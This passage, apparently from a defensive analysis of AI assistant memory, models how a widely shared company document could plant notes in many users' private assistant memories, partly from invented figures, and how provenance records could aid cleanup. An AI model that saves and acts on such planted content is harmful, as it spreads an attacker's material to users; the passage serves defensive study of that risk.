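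With GPT-5.4, perfect isolation would reduce the 200 affected sessions by only six. These figures combine measured saving rates with invented values for everything else, and few documents reach a whole company in a day. But a new expenses policy or a template for client reports might reach nearly everyone that quickly, and then how often the assistant saves what it reads would matter more than whether the stores are isolated from each other.

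Cleaning up would also be harder. An administrator can delete one bad note from a team's shared memory, but may not be able to look into 388 private memories. If each note includes a record of the document it came from, the software can find and delete the copies without anyone reading the rest of a person's memory. The company would have to correct or remove the document first, or the next person to ask about it could plant the note again.
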